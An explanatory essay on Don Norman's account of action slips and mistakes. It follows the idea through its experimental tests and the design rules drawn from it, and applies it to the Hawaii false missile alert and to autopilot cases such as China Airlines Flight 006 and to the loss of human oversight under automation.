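# Don Norman on human error: action slips, system design and blame in automation

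## What is a slip, and why do people make them?

Donald Norman is an American cognitive scientist and designer, best known for the book *The Design of Everyday Things*. He developed his account of human error at the University of California, San Diego, around 1980. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he also advised NASA on machine intelligence and edited the journal *Cognitive Science* during this period.

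Norman bases his account on a distinction between slips and mistakes. In a slip, a person does something other than what they intended, such as reaching for the aspirin and swallowing a vitamin pill from the next bottle. In a mistake, the goal or plan is itself wrong, even if the person carries it out correctly. Someone who takes aspirin for a stomach ulcer, believing it will help, has made a mistake.

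The distinction between slips and mistakes goes back at least to August 1980, although textbooks tend to date it to 1983. Johnson (2020), in *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, cites Norman's work from 1983 for it. Norman (1980) had already drawn the distinction in *Errors in Human Performance*, a report to his American military funders. He classed errors up to and including the forming of an intention as mistakes, and errors in carrying it out as slips. The article that made the theory known, *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981), came a few months later and covers only slips. In it, Norman takes intentions as given and doesn't explain why people adopt bad plans. He sets aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, and never calls them mistakes.

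### From intention to act

The basic unit of the theory is the schema, a unit of organised memory that can direct an action or part of one. No single schema covers much, so even a simple activity needs many of them. Norman's sequence runs as follows:

1. The person forms an intention, such as driving home. The intention is itself a schema, the highest one in the sequence, and Norman calls it the parent schema.
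2. The parent schema activates child schemas for the parts of the job: keeping to the speed limit, braking, turning at the right corner. A child schema can have children of its own.
3. Each active schema waits for its trigger conditions, the circumstances that it must match, at least roughly, before it produces its action.
4. The schema fires when its activation (how ready it is to take control) and the match to its trigger conditions are jointly sufficient. More of one can make up for less of the other.

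A practised person needs to specify only the top of this structure. The rest is largely automatic, apart from a few choice points that need attention, which is why a driver can talk to a passenger all the way home. It also leaves room for error, because several intentions are usually active at once and all their schemas are ready to be triggered. In the 1980 report, Norman suspected, counterintuitively, that slips become more likely as people become more skilled.

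Norman's own example is a trip to the fish store. The route is nearly the same as his route home, so he needs only one extra schema, to be triggered where the two routes part. If that schema is not active enough when he gets there, he continues along the familiar route and, as he puts it, "I find myself home, fishless."

Norman gives no formula, so the one below and its numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that a schema's activation and match each run from 0 to 1, that its strength is their product, and that the strongest schema takes control if its strength is at least 0.4.

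| At the junction | Turn off for fish | Carry on home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver has kept the errand in mind | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Fish |
| Driver has been chatting for ten minutes | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Home, no fish |
| Driver has been chatting, then sees a seafood billboard | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Fish |

The driver in the second row has not really forgotten the errand and would remember it at once if asked. The errand's schema is strong enough to fire if it had no rival. The rule also allows a schema with an activation of 0.9 to fire on a match of only 0.45. Norman has to allow such loose matches because people do act in situations that only resemble the right one.

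A companion paper, *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980), explains the role of attention. In its model, a schema can be dormant, activated or selected, and it takes control when its activation passes a threshold. Deliberate attention guides action indirectly, by raising or lowering the activation of competing schemas. People need it mainly for new, dangerous or poorly learned tasks, or to hold back a habit. When the driver's attention is on the conversation, the fish schema loses the extra activation it needed.

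### Three sources of slips

Norman sorts slips by the stage at which things go wrong: forming the intention, activating the schemas, or triggering them.

Two kinds of slip arise when a person forms an intention. In a mode error, the person acts as if a device were in one state when it is in another, so the same control has a different effect. Norman took the name from text editors of the time, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. In a description error, the person specifies the intended act too loosely and so does it to a similar but wrong object. One person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. The two were in different rooms, but both were open containers of about the same shape.

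The largest group of slips comes from faulty activation of schemas. In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a similar but less practised one. Someone who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and said, "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King." The surroundings can also activate a schema. A man standing outside a room meant to phone the department secretary and tell her the room number, but he dialled the room number instead. One idea can also activate another by association, as when a speaker who meant Palomar Observatory told people to visit Lick Observatory, which he had lived near for years.

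Slips also happen when activation fades. A person who forgets the intention but continues the movement ends up staring into an open refrigerator, wondering why. Other losses of activation cause people to do steps out of order, skip one or repeat one. A student at a salad bar, with stray croutons in one hand and a five-dollar bill in the other, put the bill in his mouth. People forget to put water in the coffee maker. In one slip collected by the British psychologist James Reason, a person began pouring a second kettle of water into a pot of tea that was already made.

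The remaining slips occur when the right schemas are active but are triggered at the wrong time or not at all. Parts of two words can change places, as when a colleague referred to Norman and his collaborator David Rumelhart as "Ruman and Normalhart". Two candidates can also merge, so that a speaker undecided between "close" and "shut" says "clut". Sometimes people say aloud what they meant only to think. A runner who was counting steps, and had decided to say good morning to a woman ahead, answered her greeting with "Thirty-three." People also think of saying something and then fail to say it. One person thought of asking for more coffee, never did, and later complained that there was none.

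### Why people miss their own slips

People catch many slips halfway through, so something must be checking the act while it happens. According to Norman, this requires feedback about what an action has done and a comparison of that result with what the person expected. The two can be compared only if they are described at the same level, but intentions and movements are described at different levels. For example, a driver who intends to drive home turns a corner by moving the right hand down and the left hand up, and nothing in that movement shows whether it serves the intention. There must therefore be many checks, each at its own level.

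Norman's best example is a van driver who noticed that the passenger-side mirror was out of position and said, "Please adjust the window." The passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request, again saying "window". This exchange happened several times. In Norman's reading, the driver had specified the intention too loosely, as something like "adjust that object on the right side of the van", and the word "window" fit that description. The only check still active was on pronunciation, which was correct, so nothing caught the mismatch between the word and the object he had in mind.

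This is a reconstruction after the fact, and nobody could verify it for that driver. But it does explain the common experience that trying harder at the wrong level doesn't help. People discover some slips only through their results. One woman realized she had drunk orange juice from her coffee cup only when she went to pour coffee into it. People can also notice a slip and still not stop it. In *The Psychology of Slips*, Sellen and Norman (1992) describe someone who meant to lock a door without using the chain, but put the chain on while thinking that they didn't want to.

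### The evidence, and what came after it

Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. The others came from Reason's published work, a book on pilot error, official accident reports and a classic collection of errors by pilots. His own collection included only slips that the person or an observer wrote down immediately, along with the person's thoughts at the time where possible.

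Norman gives no percentages because observers choose what to record and it is sometimes unclear what should count as an error. His aim was to sample every kind of slip, so nobody kept a complete record, and he thought that reliable rates would probably need long stretches of video. He was right to leave percentages out. The collection is evidence that all these kinds of slip occur, but not of which are common. It is also a poor test of the theory, because Norman built the theory to fit incidents like these. He said that laboratory work should come next, and picked out the trade-off between activation and match as the obvious thing to test.

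Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, cite two of Reason's diary studies. In one, 35 people reported an average of just under one slip a day each. In the other, people rated how distracted they had been when they slipped, and the median was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Diaries miss any slips the writer didn't notice.

Cooper and Shallice's main complaint was that the theory existed only in words, so nobody could be sure that a system built to its description would behave as Norman and Shallice said. They therefore built a program that makes instant coffee from a simulated breakfast tray with 13 objects. It has 22 schemas, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and a schema takes control when its activation passes 0.6. Schemas gain or lose activation from higher-level schemas, objects on the tray, rival schemas and a little random noise.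 With sensible settings, the program completes the task without error, typically in 12 actions. It makes slips when the settings are disturbed. When schemas reinforced themselves too strongly, it drank from the sugar bowl before making any coffee. When the influences from higher-level schemas and from the tray were too weak, it picked up the milk carton, tore it open and put it down again without pouring.

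The program shows that the theory can work and can fail in recognisable ways, but the demonstration has gaps. Different slips needed different disturbances, and the program never repeated a subtask after finishing another, as when someone adds sugar, then milk, then sugar again.

Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), doubted that schemas exist as separate units. One of their objections uses the example of a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, it cannot vary with the customer. If he has several, the theory treats them as unrelated, even though adding sugar is obviously one skill. They also asked how anybody could learn a hierarchy of schemas without already knowing where one chunk of behaviour ends and the next begins.

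Their alternative was a recurrent neural network, a set of simple units whose activity at each step feeds into the next. They trained it to make coffee and to make tea. No unit stands for "make coffee" or "add sugar", and knowledge of both tasks is spread across all the connections. To imitate distraction, they added random noise to the network's internal activity. At low levels of noise, it behaved much like an absent-minded person. It made mistakes mostly where one subtask ended and another began, usually by carrying out a whole subtask correctly but in the wrong place. It also produced capture errors that depended on habit. The odds of putting cream in the tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

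The network predicts that an interruption in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips than one at the end. Suppose someone making coffee is halfway through adding cream. Their next action is the same whether or not they have already added sugar, so the network's internal states for those two situations are similar, and a small disturbance can turn one into the other. The error doesn't show until the cream is finished and the person has to choose the next step. Older accounts like Norman's suggest that slips at choice points come from a lapse of attention at that moment, in which case an interruption just before the choice should cause more slips.

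Botvinick and Plaut report that the prediction held when people were interrupted while making coffee. In that experiment, 22 students made 50 cups of instant coffee per session, and four of them came back for a second session. On 80% of the cups, an experimenter interrupted with a subtraction problem, either in the middle of a subtask, just after the student had poured in an ingredient, or at the end, just after they had stirred it. The students then resumed making the coffee. They chose the wrong next subtask after 4.0% of the interruptions in the middle and 0.9% of those at the end, and never on cups without an interruption.

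That is good evidence that distraction causes slips, and it counts against explaining them purely as lapses of attention. It is weaker evidence against Norman's theory as a whole, which also allows schemas to lose activation through decay and interference. But the 1981 article gives no reason to expect the middle to be worse. There were also only 23 errors, all in a single task, and five of those were reaches that the student broke off.

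Cooper and Shallice (2006) continued the argument in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, where they compared the network with their own model and defended the traditional view that schemas and goals cause behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the program for faults in the theory. Later work has moved towards combining the strengths of both models. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, present a recurrent network that adds a link to deliberate control. In two experiments in the thesis *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people adapted their routines quite readily when circumstances changed, which is hard to explain with an account based only on which steps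 have usually gone together.

Everyday slips probably cannot show whether schemas are real components of the mind or a convenient description of what a trained network does. Schema-based models and trained networks both produce slips at the transitions between subtasks and lapses into habits that suit the surroundings. These patterns are the better-supported part of Norman's account, and they hold whichever view of schemas is correct.

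### Does the classification hold up?

Mode errors do not fit neatly into Norman's category of slips. He defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend, yet he says that in a mode error the intention, the specification of the act and its execution are all correct, and the person has misclassified the situation. A typist who makes a mode error, for example, presses the keys they meant to press. By the rule in the 1980 report, this is a mistake, because the error came before the intention was complete. Norman also says in that report that mistakes arise when people misclassify the situation, and he writes of "description mistakes", but his table lists both mode errors and description errors as slips.

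Calling the typist's error a slip can be defended, because the typist intended the keystrokes but meant them to insert a word, not to wipe out a manuscript. But then whether something counts as a slip depends on the level at which one describes the intention. If unintended effects make an act a slip, then taking aspirin for an ulcer is also a slip, because the patient did not intend the bleeding. The line between slips and mistakes is clear for the shirt in the toilet but blurred for anyone who acts correctly on a false belief about the state of a machine.

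The subtypes also overlap, as Norman admits. He lists a man who picked up his ringing office phone and shouted "Come in" under mode errors, but notes that a loose description or a captured habit could also explain the slip. The fish-store trip involves both a schema that lost activation and a routine that took over. Norman thinks most slips have several causes. If so, the categories name contributing causes, and one incident can properly have two or three. That is reasonable, but it makes counting by category risky, and Norman reports no check on whether a second person would sort the incidents as he did.

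Later schemes kept the division between slips and mistakes but changed the categories within it. Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), built on three levels of behaviour from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which the teaching handout *Types of Error* summarises as highly automated skill, the application of stored rules, and reasoning from knowledge. Reason placed slips at the skill level, along with lapses, his term for memory failures such as losing track of an intention. He divided mistakes into those caused by a bad or misapplied rule and those caused by faulty reasoning in an unfamiliar situation, and he treated deliberate rule-breaking separately, as violations. Norman adopted much of this in the 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, which divides slips into action-based and memory-lapse slips, and mistakes into rule-based, knowledge-based and memory-lapse mistakes. It still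 classes mode errors as slips.

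## How can systems be designed for people who will slip?

Slips come from the largely automatic control of skilled action, so care and training will not eliminate them. Designers can instead build equipment on the assumption that slips will happen. Norman argued for this in a 1990 commentary in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Engineers know that electrical noise corrupts signals, so they protect messages with codes that detect and correct the damage. Human error, Norman wrote, is "just as predictable as system noise, perhaps more so", and designers should plan for it in the same way.

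Norman's main case was Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft sent to Mars in 1988. Not long after launch, a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The faulty command happened to start a test sequence that engineers had stored in permanent memory for use only on the ground. The spacecraft began to tumble and never recovered. The journal *Science* blamed "malignant bad luck", and Norman asked why it was not bad design. He pointed out that if radio interference had removed the letter, people would have faulted the designers for ignoring standard practice. He knew the story only from *Science* and conceded that such press reports are unreliable. But if the report was right, either of two ordinary protections would probably have saved the spacecraft: a check that rejected any command with a letter missing, or a lock that disabled the test sequence after launch.

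The comparison with noise helps designers predict kinds of error, but not when a particular error will occur. A designer can be sure that some controller will eventually mistype a command, but cannot know which one. Unlike noise, people also get used to a safeguard and work it into their habits, which makes the designer's job harder.

### A rule for each slip

Norman had already turned his classification into advice for designers in *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error* (1983). The paper covers only slips, defined as cases where the user's intention was proper but the results did not match it. This definition fits mode errors better than the 1981 one because it refers to results. Mode errors mattered to Norman because they seemed more likely with computers than elsewhere, as he had noted in his 1980 report.

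O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes the rules and pairs most of them with a slip. To address mode errors, the system should give feedback that clearly shows its state and the options open to the user. According to MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), a set of notes for a course on interface design, a mode indicator has to appear where the person is already looking. Someone making a mode error doesn't suspect anything and so has no reason to check, which is why the Caps Lock light on a keyboard helps so little.

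To reduce description errors, designers should make different actions look and feel different, and keep dangerous commands away from common ones. Outlook 2003's menu for email attachments instead mixed Open and Save As with Remove, which undo could not reverse. To reduce capture errors, designers should avoid command sequences that begin alike. In the text editor vi, ":w" saves a file and ":wq" saves it and quits, so a person who usually types the longer command will sometimes quit when they only meant to save. For lost activation, designers should provide memory aids, such as a display of the steps the user has not yet finished.

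Norman also wanted systems to be consistent, so that a command learned in one place works the same way in another. This rule can conflict with the advice to make actions distinct. Using one key to delete both words and files would be consistent, for example, but separate keys are much safer for people who slip. The last rule is to make the system insensitive to errors, above all by making actions reversible. Unlike the other rules, it doesn't require the designer to predict which slips people will make.

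The editor in which typing "edit" destroyed a manuscript is a good test of these rules. Bravo, which Xerox developed for its Alto computer in the 1970s, shows how this could happen. In command mode, each letter was a command. E selected the whole document, D deleted the selection, I began an insertion, and T became the only text left. Undo reversed only the latest command, so it could remove the T but not restore the manuscript.

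A display of the mode would have helped only if the typist had looked at it before pressing the second key. Bravo did show at the top of the screen what the user could do next, but a person who thinks they are typing a sentence isn't looking there. Requiring a control key with every command letter would have been safer, because typing "edit" would have done nothing and the typist would soon have noticed that no text was appearing. A special command for deleting a whole document would also have worked, since Bravo used D to delete both a word and a document. An undo command that went back several steps would have reduced the loss to a few seconds' work, though it would not have prevented the slip. Reminders and distinct command sequences would not have helped, because the typist had not forgotten a step and no familiar command had taken over from a rarer one.

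### Does showing the mode work?

One way to prevent mode errors is to remove modes, as the computer scientist Larry Tesler urged in 1981. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) doubted that modes could be removed completely. Even on the supposedly modeless Apple Macintosh, typing could rename a file if one was selected but usually did little otherwise. The researchers therefore tested which kinds of feedback help people keep track of a mode.

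The researchers built a cut-down version of the text editor vi, which has one mode for typing text and another for moving around it. Twelve people who knew vi well and twelve who had never used it had to type "errorerror" after each capitalised word in a passage, 75 times in all. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped until they turned to it and clicked on a number. Each person worked under four conditions. They changed modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they typed, and the screen either turned dark pink in typing mode or stayed white.

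The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal helped more. The method of changing modes accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how the researchers counted them, and the pink screen for 4% to 5%. The pedal also helped people resume editing sooner after an interruption, but the pink screen did not. Experts who used the pedal got no further benefit from the pink screen.

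The pedal might have worked only because it used a foot and left the hands free. To check, Sellen and her colleagues ran a second experiment with 15 experts and added a pedal that people pressed once to start typing and again to stop. The held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than either the keyboard or the press-once pedal. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the mode on by physical effort, as people do with the Shift key but not with Caps Lock.

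Many of the experts pressed Escape an extra time to make sure they were in command mode, which does no harm in vi. If those extra presses count as errors, the press-once pedal did better than the keyboard; otherwise there was no significant difference. The experts had invented this safeguard for an editor that didn't show its mode. It wouldn't have worked with the press-once pedal, because an extra press would have changed the mode.

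These experiments are good evidence for Norman's rule about feedback, but they also show that a visual signal may achieve little. Turning the whole screen pink had a modest effect, so a small symbol in a corner would presumably do less. Sound may be more useful. Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Monk in which playing a different keystroke sound for each mode cut mode errors by a third. The tests were narrow, however, because people did one artificial task for about an hour, under constant interruption, with only two modes to track.

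### Confirmation, undo and constraints

Many programs try to prevent errors by asking "Are you sure?" This is weak protection against slips, because people confirm the action they believe they took. Someone who has selected the wrong file and pressed Delete does want to delete a file, so they answer yes. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman explains that people attend to the action rather than the thing it will affect. He recommends displaying both prominently.

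Repetition makes the problem worse. According to the MIT notes, a person who sees the same box at every deletion learns to press Delete and then OK as a single routine, without reading anything. In Norman's terms, the same schema then produces both the slip and the confirmation. A confirmation works better when the user can't answer it from habit. If Bravo had asked for Y or N before deleting a whole document, the typist's next letter, I, would not have been a valid answer, and the editor could have waited for one.

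Undo still works when a person discovers the slip only from its results. The MIT notes therefore generally recommend it over confirmation, and reserve confirmation for operations that are very hard to reverse. But undo helps only if the person notices the slip in time, and it can't reverse effects outside the machine, such as a printed page or a message that others have read.

A constraint blocks the wrong action. Norman's example is the car, which needs several fluids that would do serious damage in the wrong tank. Manufacturers keep the filling points apart, and they can also give the openings different shapes and sizes. This works even if the driver is distracted or forgetful. But the designer must know in advance which actions are wrong in which circumstances, and may block a rare action that somebody needs.

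These measures slow people down, and skilled users notice the delay most. A confirmation box doubles the number of button presses for every deletion. Modes exist partly because they let a few keys do many jobs, so an editor without them needs key combinations or menus. Most people choose to work at a speed that keeps slips rare without eliminating them, and they may look for ways around a safeguard that slows them down.

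A safer design can also be faster. In the first of the pedal experiments, both experts and novices finished sooner with the pedal than with the keyboard, although most of the experts had used the keyboard method for years. Even so, of the 11 experts who ranked the systems properly, five preferred the pedal, five the keyboard and one the pink screen. A slower method is easiest to justify when an action is rare, serious and impossible to undo.

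### The Hawaii missile alert

Sending a missile warning to an entire state is an action of that kind. On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned people across the state by phone and television that a ballistic missile was on its way. There was no missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. The first official account described a slip. Governor David Ige said an employee had "pushed the wrong button" (Fortune, 2018).

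The software certainly made a slip easy. The agency had adopted it only the month before, and it listed test alerts and live alerts in the same drop-down menu. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, presented its first findings on 30 January. Wiley (2018) told the commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the software displayed the same question before a test as before a live alert: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It gave no further chance to review the text. An officer who meant to send a test but picked the wrong item would have had good reason to click yes. Other agencies commonly kept live alerts behind a separate log-in option or in a separate program, and some software marked them with colours or watermarks.

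By the employee's account, however, the error was a mistake, because he chose the menu item he meant to choose. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack. The employee said in a written statement that he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real.

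The investigators had trouble establishing which it was. The employee refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said it therefore could not fully judge whether he had sent the live alert on purpose or by accident. Wiley added that the employee had at least remembered the misplaced sentence correctly. Oliveira (2018), a retired brigadier general who investigated for the state, reported in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that all the other warning staff had clearly heard "exercise". Colleagues said the man had confused drills with real events at least twice before. When one of them told him to send the cancellation, he sat without responding, and another took over his mouse. The earlier confusions make a mistake more plausible, but he might have frozen after discovering either kind of error. The FCC's final report nonetheless stated as fact that he had believed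 the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*.

The answer matters because the two kinds of error need different remedies. The table shows how the main proposals from the state and federal investigations apply to each possibility.

| Remedy | If he picked the wrong item | If he believed the attack was real |
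|---|---|---|
| A prompt that names a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert" | Likely to catch it | No help, because he would confirm |
| Separate screens for tests and live alerts | Likely to prevent it | No help |
| Drill recordings without "this is not a drill" | Little help | Likely to prevent it |
| Approval by a second officer | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it, because the others knew it was a drill |
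| A correction message ready to send | Shortens the panic | Shortens the panic |

The first two remedies are the kind that would follow from Norman's 1983 rules, but by the employee's own account they would not have helped. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later recommended that alert software let officers preview and cancel messages, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New missile alert report urges FEMA to make changes* (2018) reported. A preview would not have helped either, because an officer who believed the attack was real would have read the message and found it correct.

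Approval by a second officer covers both possibilities. McGinnis (2018) told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that it would have prevented the false alert, because only the sender thought the threat was real. That argument depends on the second officer having understood the situation independently. If the recording had fooled everyone in the room, the second officer would have approved the alert too. A second approval also takes time, and the agency's checklist for a real attack listed the alert among the tasks for the first five minutes.

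A missile alert cannot be undone. The colleague's cancellation stopped the system from repeating the alert, but it did not recall the messages already on people's phones or inform people that they were safe. The agency had not planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready, and its staff wrongly believed that they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency before sending one. The state agency has since written a template for correcting false alerts and required two officers to validate every alert and test. These were sensible first steps because neither depends on knowing whether the employee made a slip or a mistake.

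## Why does automation make errors harder to catch?

Anyone who supervises a machine needs an independent understanding of the situation, as does a second officer who has to approve a missile alert. Automation tends to erode that understanding. When an autopilot or a plant controller takes over the routine work, the person who used to do it watches for trouble instead. That person can end up out of the loop, still responsible for the system but no longer following its state closely enough to step in.

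In the 1980s, critics often blamed "overautomation" for making errors harder to catch. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, Norman blamed missing feedback. He thought the automation of the day had an intermediate level of intelligence that caused problems. It could take control away from people, but it couldn't handle every abnormality or keep people informed of what it was doing. He concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

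### Three flights

Norman's main example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. In Norman's version, the outer right engine slowly lost power, which would normally have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could, and by then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

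The timings in the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), complicate this version. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when turbulence made its speed fluctuate. An automatic system reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again, but the outer right engine didn't respond. The flight engineer saw this on his gauges, tried the throttle by hand and told the captain the engine had flamed out.

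The captain left the autopilot on. It could resist the pull to the right by turning the control wheel to the left, but it couldn't use the rudder, which the training manual recommended for this situation.

| Time since the engine failed to respond | Control wheel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | Centred | Wings level |
| 1 min 20 s | 7° left | Banked about 2° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Banked about 3° left |
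| 2 min 48 s | At or near the limit | Wings level, rolling right |
| 3 min 23 s | About 22° left | Banked 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | Banked 64° right |

At 2 minutes 48 seconds the wings were level, but the autopilot had already moved the controls as far as it could. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and he disconnected the autopilot only to get the nose down faster. The aircraft rolled over, with its nose nearly 70 degrees down, and fell into cloud, where he could not tell which way up it was. When he could see the horizon again, he regained control and steadied the aircraft at about 9,500 feet. The dive tore off parts of the tail. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

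The crew knew what had failed and had more than three minutes, but they didn't know how hard the autopilot was working to keep the aircraft level. The NTSB supports Norman on this point, concluding that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Crews on two earlier flights had safely dealt with a loss of power in the same engine.

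Better feedback could still have helped. By the NTSB's timings, an alert when the autopilot reached its limit would have given the captain 67 seconds' notice before he took over, and an alert as the autopilot's correction grew would have given him more.

In another of Norman's cases, from a voluntary report to NASA, the crew discovered the problem in time. Their airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was correcting the imbalance without alerting them. The flight engineer noticed that a tank he wasn't using was emptying, and mentioned it. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the pilots switched off the autopilot, the aircraft, which was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, began to roll.

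Norman's remaining case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach and died, possibly before the crash. The first officer had told him they were too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and 25 percent of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realise what was wrong and correct it.

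### The talking first officer

Norman asks the reader to imagine two captains who have stopped flying the plane themselves, one after handing control to an autopilot and the other after handing it to a first officer flying by hand. A first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have said, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started looking for the reason. An autopilot of the time kept turning the wheel without alerting the captain that anything was wrong.

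Designers leave out this kind of feedback because the machine works without it. An engineer building a device to keep an aircraft level is finished once the device does that. Only the crew need to know how much the device is correcting, and only if something goes wrong.

Norman thought adding alarms was a poor remedy, because each instrument sounds at its own fixed threshold and the crew soon have too many unreliable warnings. He wanted something closer to the informal chatter of an experienced crew, which keeps everybody up to date without demanding attention. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report an unusual correction or a fuel leak, but Norman admitted that nobody in 1989 knew how to build a system that could recognise the next, unforeseen anomaly and mention it at the right moment.

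Norman's evidence is thin. He chose three cases that suited his argument and had no count of the flights on which silent compensation did no harm. He also accepted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. The Cape Cod crash shows that silence can be dangerous without an autopilot, but it doesn't rule out that autopilots add danger of their own. It also weakens the comparison between an autopilot and a first officer, since people fall silent too. On Flight 006 the first officer did warn the captain about the bank, but he had been busy on the radio and noticed it only around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

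The crews already had much of the information. The autopilot turned the control wheel in front of them, and on Flight 006 the instrument showing the bank was right next to the airspeed indicator that the captain was staring at. Norman answers that feedback must bring a problem to people's attention, and a slowly turning wheel doesn't. He had some support for this from an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, which he took part in while writing the paper. The flight engineer there also missed the turning wheel, despite having read the original report. But if feedback counts only when people notice it, any missed signal becomes proof of bad feedback, and the theory is hard to refute. It needs an independent way to predict which signals people will notice.

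The pedal experiments by Sellen and her colleagues suggest that people are less likely to forget a mode they maintain by physical effort than one shown on a screen. The NTSB reasoned similarly that if the captain of Flight 006 had been flying by hand, he would have had to make the growing correction himself and would probably have been more alert to it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Before Norman, Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until it is too late. She advised that automatic systems should monitor for unusual corrections and "should fail obviously". Norman cites her paper and agrees with its description of the problem.

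They differ over how much feedback can fix. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, and several of her difficulties would remain even if the machine reported everything perfectly:

- Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again by the time the automation fails. That is also when the job calls for more skill than usual.
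- It takes time to build up a picture of what a process is doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
- Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- If a computer makes decisions faster and on more information than a person can, the person has no way to check them as they happen.

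Besides giving operators information, she therefore recommended regular practice at manual control, simulator training, and automatic shutdown where it is cheap and simple. She noted that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

Norman mentions the loss of skill but draws what he calls the opposite conclusion, that the automation is not powerful enough. Bainbridge's argument raises a problem for this conclusion. A more capable machine might report on itself better, but it would also fail less often, so its supervisor would have less practice and less reason to pay attention. Flight 006 partly supports both views. The captain lacked a clear signal, as Norman argued, but he had also never had an engine fail outside a simulator, and he had to take over an aircraft already banked at 64 degrees.

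### Partly automated cars

By 2014 Norman had moved closer to Bainbridge. In his talk that year, *The Human Side of Automation*, he stressed that people cannot monitor a reliable machine for long, however much feedback it gives. He recalled his earlier paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent, but the paper had attributed the danger to a lack of feedback.

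Norman worried about partial automation, which does most of a task but relies on a person to take over when it fails. Pilots usually have several minutes to deal with a problem at cruising height, and many practise emergencies in a simulator every six months. A driver has one or two seconds, during which a car at 60 miles an hour covers 90 to 180 feet, and has probably had no training since passing the driving test. Norman was enthusiastic about fully automated cars, which he expected to save many lives. He saw the danger in the earlier stages of automation, when the law might require drivers to take over even though they would be unable to.

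Engineers usually automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Norman wanted people to collaborate with automation rather than supervise it. He proposed that the driver should keep making the larger decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car did the precise steering and braking. The car would also have to warn the driver when it was nearing its limits, for instance by vibrating the steering wheel or seat.

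Norman forecast that partial automation would reduce the number of accidents but make the remaining ones worse. The talk has no crash figures or attention measurements from partly automated cars to test either claim. He extrapolated from aviation and from laboratory studies of vigilance, and his only worked example of collaboration was a system for controlling disaster-rescue robots. It's not obvious that choosing a speed would keep a driver alert enough to spot a lorry pulling out two seconds ahead.

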